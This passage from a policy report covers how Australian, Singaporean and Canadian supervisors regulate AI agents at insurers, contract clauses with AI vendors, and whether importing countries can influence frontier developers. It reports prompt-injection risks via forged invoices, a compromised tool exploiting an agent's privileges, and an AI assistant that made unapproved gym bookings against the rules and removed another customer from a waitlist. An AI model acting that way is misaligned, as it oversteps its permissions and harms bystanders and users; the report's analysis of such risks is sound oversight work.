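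These standards mainly protect the insurer's soundness and its service to customers in general. A single wrongly rejected claim is more a matter for ASIC, Australia's financial conduct regulator, or a complaints body. The neighbour with the damaged fence benefits only indirectly, if APRA's pressure makes the agent more reliable.

### Canada's bulletins and guidelines

Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), gives the most detailed advice on agents' access. Its July 2026 bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that each agent have its own identity, only the permissions it needs, and credentials that expire quickly. If an insurer's AI agent used an employee's login instead of its own, the records would not show whether the agent or the employee had made a payment. Firms can also limit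 agents to a list of approved tools, require approval for high-impact actions and review the logs.

The bulletin treats models, data, tools and agents as technology assets that need formal control. An update to any of them, or to an agent's prompts, can change how the agent behaves. Under this approach, a claims manager would need the same kind of approval to reword an agent's instructions as a programmer would need to change the payment software. OSFI also recommends that firms test what happens when AI fails, keep manual fallbacks, and require suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI.

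An earlier OSFI bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026), treats the most advanced models as an external threat. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software weaknesses, combine them and produce attacks at machine speed, leaving firms less time to repair their systems. The insurer faces this threat whether or not it uses agents, though an agent with broad access would give an attacker more to exploit.

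OSFI's *Technology Risk Bulletin* explains that such bulletins are not regulatory expectations and that institutions can apply the recommended practices at their discretion. However, OSFI's existing guidelines on technology, operational resilience and suppliers do apply to AI systems, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* stresses. The insurer can therefore restrict its agent differently, but it should be able to show OSFI that this satisfies those guidelines.

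The revised Guideline E-23 addresses the growing use of AI and comes into force on 1 May 2027, according to BLG (2025). The guideline deals with model risk, the danger that a firm loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it.

In all three countries, the documents with the most detail about agents have the least legal force. Australia's binding standards do not need to mention AI, and APRA's letter has only a few lines on agents. Singapore's guidelines cover AI in general, while SAFR, which describes an agent's controls step by step, is not even a supervisory expectation. OSFI's precise advice on credentials is optional. Supervisors can therefore change the details quickly without rewriting their rules. But an insurer can defend almost any reasonable-looking control, and a supervisor may have to wait for something to go wrong before it can show that the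 control was inadequate.

### The insurer's contract, clause by clause

Suppose the insurer is Australian and is about to renew its contract with the software vendor that supplies the agent's platform. It has no contract with the model's developer, so it has to make any demands on the developer through the vendor. APRA's review found little evidence of contract terms written for AI, so the insurer probably has to add several.

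APRA expects a regulated firm to map its supply chain, so the firm starts by requiring disclosure from its AI vendor. The vendor must name the model and version, the developer, the cloud company and the countries where the data goes, and complete an AI Card. The vendor can answer most of these questions itself, but only the developer can describe the training data, and the developer may well refuse.

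A clause on model updates is more likely to affect the developer. The insurer wants, say, 30 days to repeat its tests with forged invoices and hidden instructions before a new version handles real claims. The vendor can promise this for its own software, but for the model it depends on the developer to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available for a while. If the developer gives only two weeks' notice, the vendor must negotiate a longer period, find another model or reject the clause. Fintech News Singapore expects most vendors to accept a duty to announce material changes. That is plausible, since giving notice is much less of a burden for a supplier than revealing its training data.

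The insurer can cite CPS 230 when it asks the vendor for audit rights. If its claims processing depends on the platform, the contract has to give APRA access to documents and premises, and a vendor that refuses will struggle to sell to any Australian insurer for claims processing. Audit rights over the developer are harder to get because it is the vendor's supplier. The vendor can pass on the security certificates and audit reports that the developer gives to all its customers. These may show that the developer protects its servers, but they will not show how often the model misreads invoices.

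The insurer must report a material security incident to APRA within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A slow vendor could delay that report, so the insurer asks the vendor to report any incident within 24 hours, including one at the developer. This gives the vendor its own reason to ask the developer for prompt notice.

The contract should also restrict what suppliers do with customers' data. The insurer can forbid the vendor and its subcontractors from using claims to train models, and require notice before they change how they store or process data. The ban on training directly affects how models are trained, but only slightly, because it excludes only one company's data.

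Finally, the insurer needs to be able to switch platforms or models. The vendor agrees to hand over the agent's instructions, logs and test cases in a form another platform can use, and to keep a second model ready. The insurer must test that model too, because a different model can make different decisions from the same instructions. No contract could have prevented the suspension of Anthropic's two models in June 2026, so the insurer also needs enough claims handlers to manage without the agent.

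Clauses like these give the insurer information, time to react and an alternative supplier. The developer may have to announce updates earlier or report incidents faster, but none of the clauses requires it to make the model more resistant to hidden instructions. The insurer could ask the vendor to guarantee a level of resistance, but the vendor would have little reason to agree, since it could not improve a model that fell short.

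### When a supplier refuses

The main objection to this approach is that one insurer has little bargaining power against a global software company, and even less against a frontier developer. Vetting suppliers is also difficult. In a survey of participants at a Canadian forum on AI security in finance, 56 percent raised concerns about it, according to Mondaq.

The MindForge handbook suggests several substitutes for information that a supplier will not provide. The supplier can promise to compensate the institution for certain losses, such as the cost of a copyright claim over training data. The institution can test the product itself before buying it. An outside auditor can also examine the supplier's controls and report on them, without giving the institution direct access.

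Compensation, tests before purchase and outside audits each have limits. Compensation arrives after the harm and does little for an insurer that has lost its customers' trust. A test before purchase covers only the version tested, so it becomes less useful with every update. An auditor can confirm that a supplier follows a recognised standard, but the standard may not cover what the insurer needs to know. An insurer would do best to combine outside audits with its own repeated tests, although a small insurer may not be able to afford them.

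Supervisors can improve a firm's chances of getting the terms it needs from an AI vendor by making similar demands of every firm they license. Bird & Bird's *Singapore* notes that MAS's draft calls for contractual protections, contingency plans and continuing oversight of third-party AI. Australia's APRA wants much the same, and the recommendations of Canada's OSFI are similar. A vendor that sells to banks and insurers in all three countries could therefore write one set of terms for them, and would risk losing many customers if it refused to meet these demands. APRA also plans to engage with AI suppliers itself, so an insurer might not have to negotiate with them alone.

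This pressure also has a limit. If every leading supplier refused audits, a supervisor could tell firms to stop using their models for important work. But APRA warns in its letter that firms that fail to embrace AI may put themselves at a strategic disadvantage. A supervisor that holds this view will hesitate to forbid the best models over a missing audit clause, and suppliers can infer this from the letter.

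A more credible threat is to restrict the agent, which APRA can do without the developer's consent. APRA could accept that the developer will not open its records and therefore require a person to approve every payment. The insurer would lose some of the savings from automation and have a stronger incentive to find a more open supplier.

### Sectors without a comparable supervisor

Most companies that use agents have no supervisor like MAS or APRA. A recruitment agency or an online shop must obey general laws, but no regulator routinely examines how it controls its software. In Singapore, the main advice on agents available to such firms is IMDA's voluntary framework. The government was still reviewing safeguards on the day MAS issued its guidelines (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

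Some benefits of financial supervisors' rules may spread to other sectors. A vendor that builds a system to warn banks about model updates can warn its other customers at little extra cost. But it could also offer the better terms only to customers whose regulators require them, or charge other customers extra.

Health care has strong regulators, but they approach software differently from financial supervisors. In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The maker normally has to show that the product is safe and performs as intended before selling it, and a foreign maker needs an Australian sponsor. These duties bind the supplier directly, so the hospital does not have to impose them by contract. They rarely apply to the developer of the underlying model, because a general-purpose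 model has no specific medical purpose.

The test also leaves out much of what an agent might do in a hospital. A tool that suggests a diagnosis is probably a medical device, but an agent that reads referral letters and books appointments probably is not. Such an agent could still harm a patient by booking an urgent case three months away. That risk depends on the agent's permissions and on whether a nurse checks the bookings. A financial supervisor would ask an insurer about both, but medical device law mainly regulates the product and its maker.

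## Whether importing countries can influence frontier developers

An insurer can secure notice of a model update by contract, but it cannot secure a model that better resists hidden instructions, because only the developer can make that improvement. Most frontier developers are under US or Chinese jurisdiction. Researchers disagree about how much leverage other governments have, meaning the ability to make a foreign developer take safety measures it would not otherwise have taken. Some think importing countries could affect how companies train frontier models. Others expect such attempts to fail and provoke retaliation, and want these countries to secure their access to AI and govern its use instead. A third group has examined the importing countries' own rules and found gaps that governments can close whatever the developers do.

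### Markets, purchases, chips and sites

An importing country's government can forbid companies to sell or use a model there unless it meets certain conditions. Suppose one government required any model in a payment agent to pass a test of resistance to hidden instructions. The developer would presumably choose the cheapest of four options: improve the model for all its customers, make a separate version for that country, leave the market, or ask its own government to get the rule withdrawn.

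Suppose the country brings the developer 300 million dollars of profit a year, and the developer can comply with the country's rule either by making a separate version, which would cost 200 million, or by improving the model for everyone, which would cost 50 million. The developer would improve the model for everyone, so the country would have influenced a company over which it has no direct authority. If the improvement also slowed the model and lost the company 250 million dollars of business elsewhere, a separate version would be cheaper. If the country brought in only 30 million a year, the developer would leave. The figures are invented, but they show why whether a rule works can depend on the size of the country's market.

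Carrying out the threat would also hurt the country that makes it. If the developer leaves, the insurer must move its agent to another model or process claims by hand, and every other local firm that relied on the model faces a similar choice. Their combined losses could easily exceed the profit the developer gives up, which makes the threat hard to believe. A good alternative model would make it more credible. The Chinese open-weight models that Brookings describes as cheap and close to the frontier are one candidate, though the importer would have no more say over how they are trained than it has over the current model.

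Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that South Korea's AI Basic Act covers even activity abroad that affects the Korean market only indirectly, which may make its scope wider than that of the EU's AI Act. The law's fines are too small to matter to a frontier developer, but the science ministry can also order a company to stop a practice, which can put its sales at risk.

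A government can also set conditions as a customer. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2026 Japanese guideline under which ministries that buy generative AI use check sheets to require tests, and verify the product before release and again after a major model update. Only companies that sell to the government have to comply. The main drawbacks for the state are some delay and perhaps a higher price, but one government is a small customer for a company that sells worldwide. The governments of several large economies would have more influence if they all asked for the same evidence. Purchasing conditions can also be used to favour domestic suppliers, although Schwab and colleagues found no instrument that did so.

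A few middle powers have much stronger leverage through the chip supply chain. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce them, and South Korean companies make much of their memory. If one of these governments held back exports, developers would struggle to build their next data centres, though the chips they already own would keep working. The policy researcher Anton Leicht, who criticises outside pressure on developers in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that this leverage is real but calls its use "economically suicidal". The exporting country would lose some of its best customers, and the United States could withhold the design software and parts that the same industry imports. Australia and Canada have no comparable position in chipmaking.

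Developers also need land, electricity and permits, and they look for some of these abroad. A host government could make inspections or incident reports a condition of building a data centre, but the company can take its project to another country before construction starts. Once the data centre is built, the company cannot move it, but adding conditions then will discourage the next investor. If the site only runs finished models, the conditions also come too late to affect training.

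### Coalitions and their weak points

Importers could combine their markets. Ten countries worth 30 million dollars each would together have as much influence as the large market in the example above, if all ten kept the condition. But each would be tempted to drop it quietly and attract the investment that the others had turned away.

Importing countries would also have to agree on which models they meant. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, so the developer of a model between the two thresholds has extra duties in the EU but none of the corresponding ones in South Korea. Most of the other jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied define general-purpose AI by a written description or by the kind of content it produces, so they have no numerical threshold to align.

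Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, are pessimistic about global coordination under present conditions. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of their 2026 argument, private firms hold the data on what models can do, great-power rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions lack enforcement power. Wilkinson and colleagues think meaningful coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. That gives importing countries a reason to prepare common tests and reporting channels now, even if they cannot yet use them to pressure anyone.

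The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed a far more drastic approach. According to Leicht, who opposes it, middle powers would try to influence frontier development by threatening to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure. He credits the organisations with honesty about how much pressure it would take to stop the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If superintelligence threatened the survival of every country, preventing it might be worth even severe economic losses.

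But few governments believe this strongly enough to act on it. Leicht objects that the plan offers no way to back out once it has begun, and that any member would gain a great deal by defecting. A threat of sabotage would also turn a dispute about safety into one about national security, where the United States has many more ways to respond.

### Why some rules change a model everywhere and others do not

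Market access gives a country influence over training only if the developer finds it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to treat that country separately. The spread of rules in this way is known as the Brussels effect, and the usual example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Once companies had rebuilt their systems for storing data and obtaining consent, they had no economic reason to maintain a weaker system for other countries.

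Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that AI law will usually spread like this. The expensive part of an AI product is the trained model, which can stay the same in every market. Regulators mostly ask for documents about the model, such as risk assessments and disclosures. A developer can give customers in Europe a full set and customers elsewhere a much smaller one at little extra cost.

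ITIF expects that, under South Korea's duty to label AI-generated content, users will see labels on services that comply with Korean law but unlabelled material on platforms hosted abroad.

Changes to the model itself are harder to confine to one country, because the developer would have to tune, test and host a separate version and repeat the work with each update. Iradukunda (2025), also cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all apply at the level of the model, and that the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it because a separate version for each market would be expensive. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception to his argument if the EU specifies its requirements early enough to affect development.

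A developer can apply some safety measures in one country without changing the model itself, such as filtering requests or switching off a tool. A government that requires a model to refuse certain requests may therefore get only a local filter. A requirement to test models before release is more likely to have effects in other countries. If a developer finds a dangerous capability while testing for one regulator, it could still release the model elsewhere, but it could no longer claim that it didn't know about the danger.

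Rules can also spread when legislatures copy them. Park describes the Korean Act as a less stringent version of the EU's, and lists Brazil, Chile and Vietnam among the countries that have passed or are considering general AI laws. But Schwab and colleagues report that other countries mainly copied the EU law's treatment of high-risk uses, and that none of the other jurisdictions they studied had adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Copying has therefore added little pressure on frontier developers so far.

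### Leicht's case against pressure from outside

Leicht addresses people who worry about severe risks from AI and work on policy outside the United States and China. Many of them believe that the main dangers arise during development, so they look for ways to use middle powers to influence the two countries where frontier development happens. Leicht criticizes this approach, including the use of market-entry rules. He argues that such a rule effectively regulates development when a company has to change how it develops a model to enter a vital market.

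Leicht notes that the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act and that the technology moves faster than the European Commission. He thinks the safety chapter of the code of practice is an effective tool, but doubts that the EU could enforce a requirement that became a serious burden. A developer could then enlist the US administration and use its own economic weight to avoid the requirement, as in the earlier example of asking the home government to get a rule withdrawn. If that option is easy and reliable, a large market no longer guarantees influence. The EU would still obtain more transparency, but Leicht is unsure how much that adds to California's Senate Bill 53.

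Leicht then argues that such pressure will become less effective over time. A rule like the GDPR works best on the first attempt, when mid-level officials can build a compliance system before politicians in other countries take much notice. AI is now a prominent political issue, and the US administration watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies, so European governments have to fear retaliation. Leicht does not expect a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation of American AI either. He is even more sceptical of treaties and of the campaign for "red lines" at the United Nations, because he sees no way that a US government would let other countries decide its AI policy.

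The attempt also has drawbacks, in his view. Opponents in the United States can dismiss safety rules as a European import. In middle powers, advocates who ask their government to use scarce bargaining power for the good of the world lose credibility with officials who care about the national interest. They also use up talent and money that could go to more achievable work.

Leicht wants them to help middle powers prepare for AI that those countries cannot control. Criminals may use it against rich countries whose governments are slow to build defences. If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, those governments will also have less to tax and redistribute. A badly prepared middle power could become involved in a conflict or, in desperation, try to halt AI development by cutting off chip supplies.

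Such countries also need a dependable supply of frontier AI. Leicht has co-written a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, and Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, makes the case from the importer's side. He thinks few middle powers should try to build frontier models, because they lack the capital, energy and chips, and a failing national project can absorb money for years before anyone admits it. Ordinary subscriptions and software access are too unreliable for a whole economy, since the supplier can change the price, the terms or the model. He recommends government-backed agreements with several developers, and matches protections to three dangers:

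| Danger | Protection |
|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or stops offering its best version | Software that lets firms switch models, and data centre deals that do not tie them to one developer |
| Computing power runs short and the supplier serves other customers first | Several suppliers with data centres in different places, and some domestic capacity |
| The supplier or its government cuts the country off | Secure domestic data centres for national security uses, and a less capable model from a dependable ally as a fallback |

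Leicht considers a complete cut-off unlikely because it would destroy the exporter's credibility. Even so, the temporary suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 supports his advice to have alternatives ready.

### Replies to Leicht

Leicht writes that middle powers must use their positions in supply bottlenecks aggressively and negotiate together to get good terms. A chip-producing country that can bargain for guaranteed access could ask for 30 days' notice of model updates in the same negotiation. Leicht could object that every safety term uses up bargaining power that the country needs for access. That objection is more convincing for terms that place a heavy burden on the developer than for notice of updates, prompt incident reports or continued availability of an older version, which burden the developer little and help the importer's own firms.

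Foreign rules may also be useful as insurance, even if they add little to what developers do today. Leicht's comparison with California's law assumes that the law will stay in force. Park recalls that the second Trump administration tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the clause from the bill. If a later attempt succeeded, EU law would still give developers' safety teams a legal reason to continue their tests. An administration able to override California might well put pressure on Brussels too, but it would then have to win two disputes instead of one.

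Advocates of international red lines answer Leicht's point about political attention differently. They want an agreement ready for when a disaster makes governments willing to act, which is also when Chatham House expects coordination to become feasible. Leicht knows this argument but is not persuaded, because he thinks the United States would still insist on full control of its own industry. Nobody can know in advance whether a disaster would make Washington more cooperative or more determined to keep the technology to itself.

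Critics can also object that secure access is not enough, because a country that negotiates a reliable supply of a model gets its weaknesses along with its abilities. Schwab and colleagues argue that duties on deployers cannot simply replace duties on developers. This is a serious objection to relying on deployment rules alone, but it does not refute Leicht's main claim, because an importing country may be unable to fix even an important problem.

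Leicht's argument is persuasive when a single importer makes a demand that is expensive for developers to meet. It is weaker for demands that cost developers little and for rules that require what they already do.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Leicht's critique concerns what safety advocates ask of middle powers, while Schwab and colleagues examined what these governments have written. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for provisions on general-purpose AI. They covered four areas and recorded when a completed search found nothing.

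The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions, of which 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea eight. Half of the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

| Area | What the rules contain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of systemic risks, meaning serious risks to a sector or to society | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions; 46% give the task to a public authority | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the result with a named authority |
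| Evaluation and verification | 136 provisions in 16 jurisdictions; 90 name self-assessment, and 30 provide for an independent third party | Only six are in binding law, and most provisions set no standard for passing |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes | 56% do not say who would detect a breach |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have none of their own | Only three state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

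The figures for self-assessment and independent evaluation overlap because some documents allow either. Self-assessment can be useful, since a developer knows its model best. But most of these documents don't specify the test or the pass mark, and a developer that sets both is very unlikely to fail.

Very few binding duties fall on developers. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require providers to assess systemic risks. No binding rule outside the EU requires model providers to report serious AI incidents. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose stricter duties on providers, but none has passed. Most binding law elsewhere applies to courts, online platforms, election campaigns or people who misuse AI.

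Eleven jurisdictions have set up a safety institute or similar body to evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on the results. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, can find a flaw in a model but cannot order the developer to fix it.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments have already made the change that Leicht recommends, because most of their rules concern how organisations buy, deploy and rely on AI. His criticism therefore applies better to the advocates than to most of the governments they advise. But few middle powers have tried to bind a frontier developer, so the count cannot show whether he is right about how much leverage these governments have.

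The study has other limits. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe middle powers in general. They counted each relevant section of a document as at least one provision, which gives long documents more weight. They left out defence and national security, and they drew their categories partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU covers those categories so thoroughly. They also did not observe whether companies follow the rules.

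### South Korea's Article 30

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about South Korea. They state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but in their section on evaluation they count Article 30 of the Korean AI Basic Act as one of two provisions that impose one. The other is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial tests.

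The Korean Act supports what the abstract says about certification. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's English version (2026), Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while the titles of the next two articles, on transparency and safety, begin with "Obligation". ITIF describes Article 30 as support for voluntary schemes, through which the minister provides information, administrative help and money for small firms. *Korea's New AI Law*, from the think tank ECIPE, quotes the Act's provision that companies providing high-impact AI should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance".

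The Future of Privacy Forum also does not list failure to obtain a certificate among the breaches that the ministry can investigate or fine. Schwab and colleagues probably counted Article 30 because it is part of a binding statute, but it does not require any developer to evaluate a model. Without Article 30, only three of the six binding evaluation provisions require someone to carry out an evaluation, and only the EU's applies to model developers.

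Article 32, which sets safety duties for the most advanced AI, comes closer to requiring model evaluations. It requires developers to assess risks, which they could hardly do well for a frontier model without testing it, but it does not name a particular evaluation. South Korea therefore has no binding duty to evaluate a model, and its binding duty to assess risk may not yet apply to any developer.

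### Gaps that governments can close alone

A government can give its own safety institute's findings some legal effect without a developer's consent. If the Australian institute found that a popular model often obeys instructions hidden in invoices, APRA, the financial supervisor, could require a person to approve every payment by an agent built on that model. Because governments have already paid for much of the testing capacity, Schwab and colleagues see attaching consequences to findings as the shortest step towards binding rules. An institute can test a model once it is on sale, but it usually depends on the developer's cooperation for earlier or deeper access.

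ITIF, which opposes much of the Korean Act, proposed a similar role for South Korea's institute. The institute would test deployed models in important fields, track failures and publish its findings. Supporters and opponents of regulation can agree on this because it would produce evidence about how AI performs without adding paperwork for every company.

Incident reporting rules need more improvement. Schwab and colleagues define a complete reporting duty as one that states who must receive the report, which events trigger it, how soon it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Most existing provisions lack at least one of these. For example, South Korea's financial supervisor asks firms to report immediately when an AI incident threatens the financial system, but the guidance is voluntary and sets no penalty.

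None of the mapped rules makes anyone responsible for combining reports about different models and deployers. If the same forged invoice fooled three insurers' AI agents, each insurer might report its own loss, or treat it as ordinary fraud and report nothing. A single body that received all three reports could warn the rest of the industry and tell the developer.

Some gaps can be closed by only adding to an existing rule. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection law, restricted certain commercial uses of AI in 2023. In 2026 it added a scheme that lets accredited bodies check whether companies comply.

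Domestic repairs could also help a country influence developers indirectly. A country that kept records of serious incidents could share them with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. But this works only if the EU is willing to use these powers, which Leicht doubts. The Office is also short of resources for its existing tasks.

Otherwise these measures do not change the model. They would help the insurer learn of a weakness sooner and protect its payments, but the weakness would remain until the developer decided to fix it. A published test result might encourage the developer to do so, particularly if a competitor's model performed better.

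### Predictions that would separate the views

A large importer might refuse to admit a new model until an independent tester has approved it, costing the developer several months of sales. Those who think importers have leverage expect the developer to accept the test and correct any serious fault for all its customers. Leicht expects the developer to turn to the US government and the importer to give way. If the developer complied without turning to the government, his argument would look much weaker. Compliance with a minor demand, such as advance notice of updates, would be poor evidence against him, because he does not deny that developers will accept rules that barely affect them.

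The views also lead to different predictions. If Leicht is right, each new attempt to regulate American developers from abroad should meet opposition earlier than the last. If leverage grows with the size of a coalition, shared purchasing conditions in several large economies should have more effect than Japan's have alone, even though the US government is now paying attention. Chatham House's argument suggests that coordination could become feasible after a serious international incident, while Leicht expects the United States to keep refusing outside control even then.

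If the case for domestic repairs is right, deployers in importing countries are likely to restrict or replace a faulty model sooner where a regulator can act on test results than where an institute only publishes them. This could happen even if the developer changed nothing.

Repeated tests could show whether one country's rule had affected a model in other markets. Institutes in several countries could send the same model the same set of hidden instructions before and after the rule took effect. If the model then failed less often only in the country with the rule, the developer had probably added a local filter or released a separate version. If it failed less often everywhere, the rule might have changed the model for everyone, though the institutes would still have to rule out an improvement the developer had planned anyway.

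## How much of an agent's safety its deployer can control and test

If a government cannot get a developer to fix a model, it has to rely on rules for deployers, the companies that use the model. The effect of these rules depends on how much of an agent's behaviour deployers can control and how much they can find out about the rest.

### What the insurer sets and what it inherits

The hypothetical insurer sets its agent's permissions, payment limit, human checkpoints and logs, and can switch the agent off. The developer supplies the model, including its dispositions (what it tends to do in a given situation) and its resistance to manipulation, and may update it without notice.

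The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, similarly divide the work of making agents safe between developers and operators. They ask developers to train agents on examples of attacks and in simulated environments where mistakes do no harm. They ask the organisations that operate agents to grant them few privileges, start with little autonomy and reduce it again after failures.

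| What the insurer inherits | What it can do | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in reading claims | Cap payments and send some claims to reviewers | How often the model makes them |
| Weak resistance to hidden instructions | Filter invoices and keep sensitive data out of the agent's reach | What the model does with an instruction that gets past the filter |
| A tendency to take shortcuts | Block forbidden actions in the software | The tendency itself |
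| Updates to the model | Repeat its tests, and negotiate for notice | When the developer alters or withdraws a version |

Permissions protect the insurer better than instructions in a prompt. The agencies warn that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives. But the insurer can only withhold permission for actions that the agent does not need, and because the agent has to be able to pay claims, it can also pay the wrong ones.

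Deployers do not always use the control they have. In an example from the agencies, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. Narrower permissions would have prevented much of this, and the organisation could have set them without knowing anything about the model.

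A real case from Australia is harder to blame on one party. ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber centre's parent agency, links the case to specification gaming in *When AI agents take unexpected actions* (2026). In specification gaming, an agent achieves its stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted.

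The user could have insisted on approving each step, which is the Directorate's main advice. The gym could have enforced its booking rules in its own software, for both customers and their agents. Neither could remove the model's tendency to take shortcuts. The customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no control over any of this. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers also disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people during tests.

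The Five Eyes agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the insurer's agent, which reads bank details and moves money. The agencies are not entirely consistent, since they also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take. APRA, which licenses and supervises Australian insurers, also tells them that firms slow to embrace AI may fall behind. An Australian insurer will probably give APRA's view more weight and look for controls that make a riskier use acceptable.

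### Errors that get past human review

Human review is one of those controls, and an example with invented figures shows how many errors it can catch. Suppose the insurer's agent handles 10,000 claims a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong. It sends 5 percent of all claims to reviewers, choosing the larger ones and those it would reject. These claims are harder than average and contain half of the errors. The reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in the claims they review.

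| | Claims | Errors | Errors stopped | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 500 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Not reviewed | 9,500 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

At five minutes each, the 500 reviews take about 42 hours of work a day, enough for six full-time staff. More careful reviewers could stop at most ten more errors a day, because the other 50 never reach them. The payment limit caps each of those 50 at 500 dollars, so the insurer can lose no more than 25,000 dollars a day on them, however bad the model's judgement. The limit is less help to customers the agent underpays.

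Suppose the developer updates the model without notice and the error rate doubles to 2 percent. If nothing else changes, the reviewers stop 80 errors and 120 get through, twice as many as before, even though the insurer has the same staff and controls. An attentive manager would at least notice that the reviewers were correcting the agent twice as often.

The manager would see no such sign if all the new errors were in small payments that nobody reviews. The reviewers would still stop 40 errors a day, while 160 got through. To detect this, the insurer would have to check a random sample of those payments. A sample of 200 a day would contain about one error before the update and three after it, so the change should show within a week or two. The checks would take about 17 more hours of work a day. With advance notice of the update, the insurer could instead test the new version on old claims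 before using it to pay anyone.

The calculation also assumes that errors are accidental. A fraudster who learns that nobody reads claims below 500 dollars will send forged invoices for 450, and reviewers will then see a smaller share of the errors. Letting the agent choose which small claims look doubtful would not be safe, because it may misread an invoice without signalling any uncertainty. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

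### What developers disclose about their agents

A deployer that cannot inspect a model can at least ask what its developer has found. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues searched for public information on eight aspects of safety and evaluation for each of 30 agents, and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. The business platforms that an insurer would be likely to buy had the highest share of empty entries, at 66 percent, compared with 44 percent for chat applications.

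Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system card, a developer's report on the capabilities and risks it has tested. All four come from frontier developers. Published tests of the underlying model, which other companies may rely on, leave out the tools, memory and planning software that also shape what an agent does. For example, an insurer learns little about how its agent will handle forged invoices from a test of whether the model refuses to write a phishing email.

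The index also shows that deployers depend on vendors even for the controls they are supposed to operate. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four others, including HubSpot's Breeze, could act autonomously but had no documented stop option. Twelve agents offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit. Seven of the 13 business platforms described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandboxing, which would confine an agent to a closed environment. A regulator can require the insurer to have a shutdown procedure, but the insurer needs a product that supports one.

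A company with an empty entry may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues used public sources and did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments. A large customer may be able to see confidential results that the index could not include. Business vendors publish security certificates more often than safety results, though the certificates are a poor substitute. Disclosure may have improved since the index's cut-off at the end of 2025.

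### Public institutes and their access to models

An AI safety institute could test a model once for all the companies that use it. Staufer and colleagues point out that this is easier because most agents rely on a few model families, so testers can concentrate on those. But the institutes in Australia, Canada and Singapore have small budgets. Australia's has A$29.9 million over four years, with A$3.5 million in the first, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, while Canada's has A$50 million over five years. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, puts Singapore's budget at about A$11 million a year. The UK's institute has about A$120 million a year, more than ten times as much as any of the three. These comparisons omit South Korea's institute.

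Money may also affect access. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, an Australian member of parliament argues that the UK institute gets early access to new models because of its funding. Unlike the Australian institute, it had the opportunity to test Anthropic's Mythos. Funding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the UK institute also had several years to build expertise that developers value.

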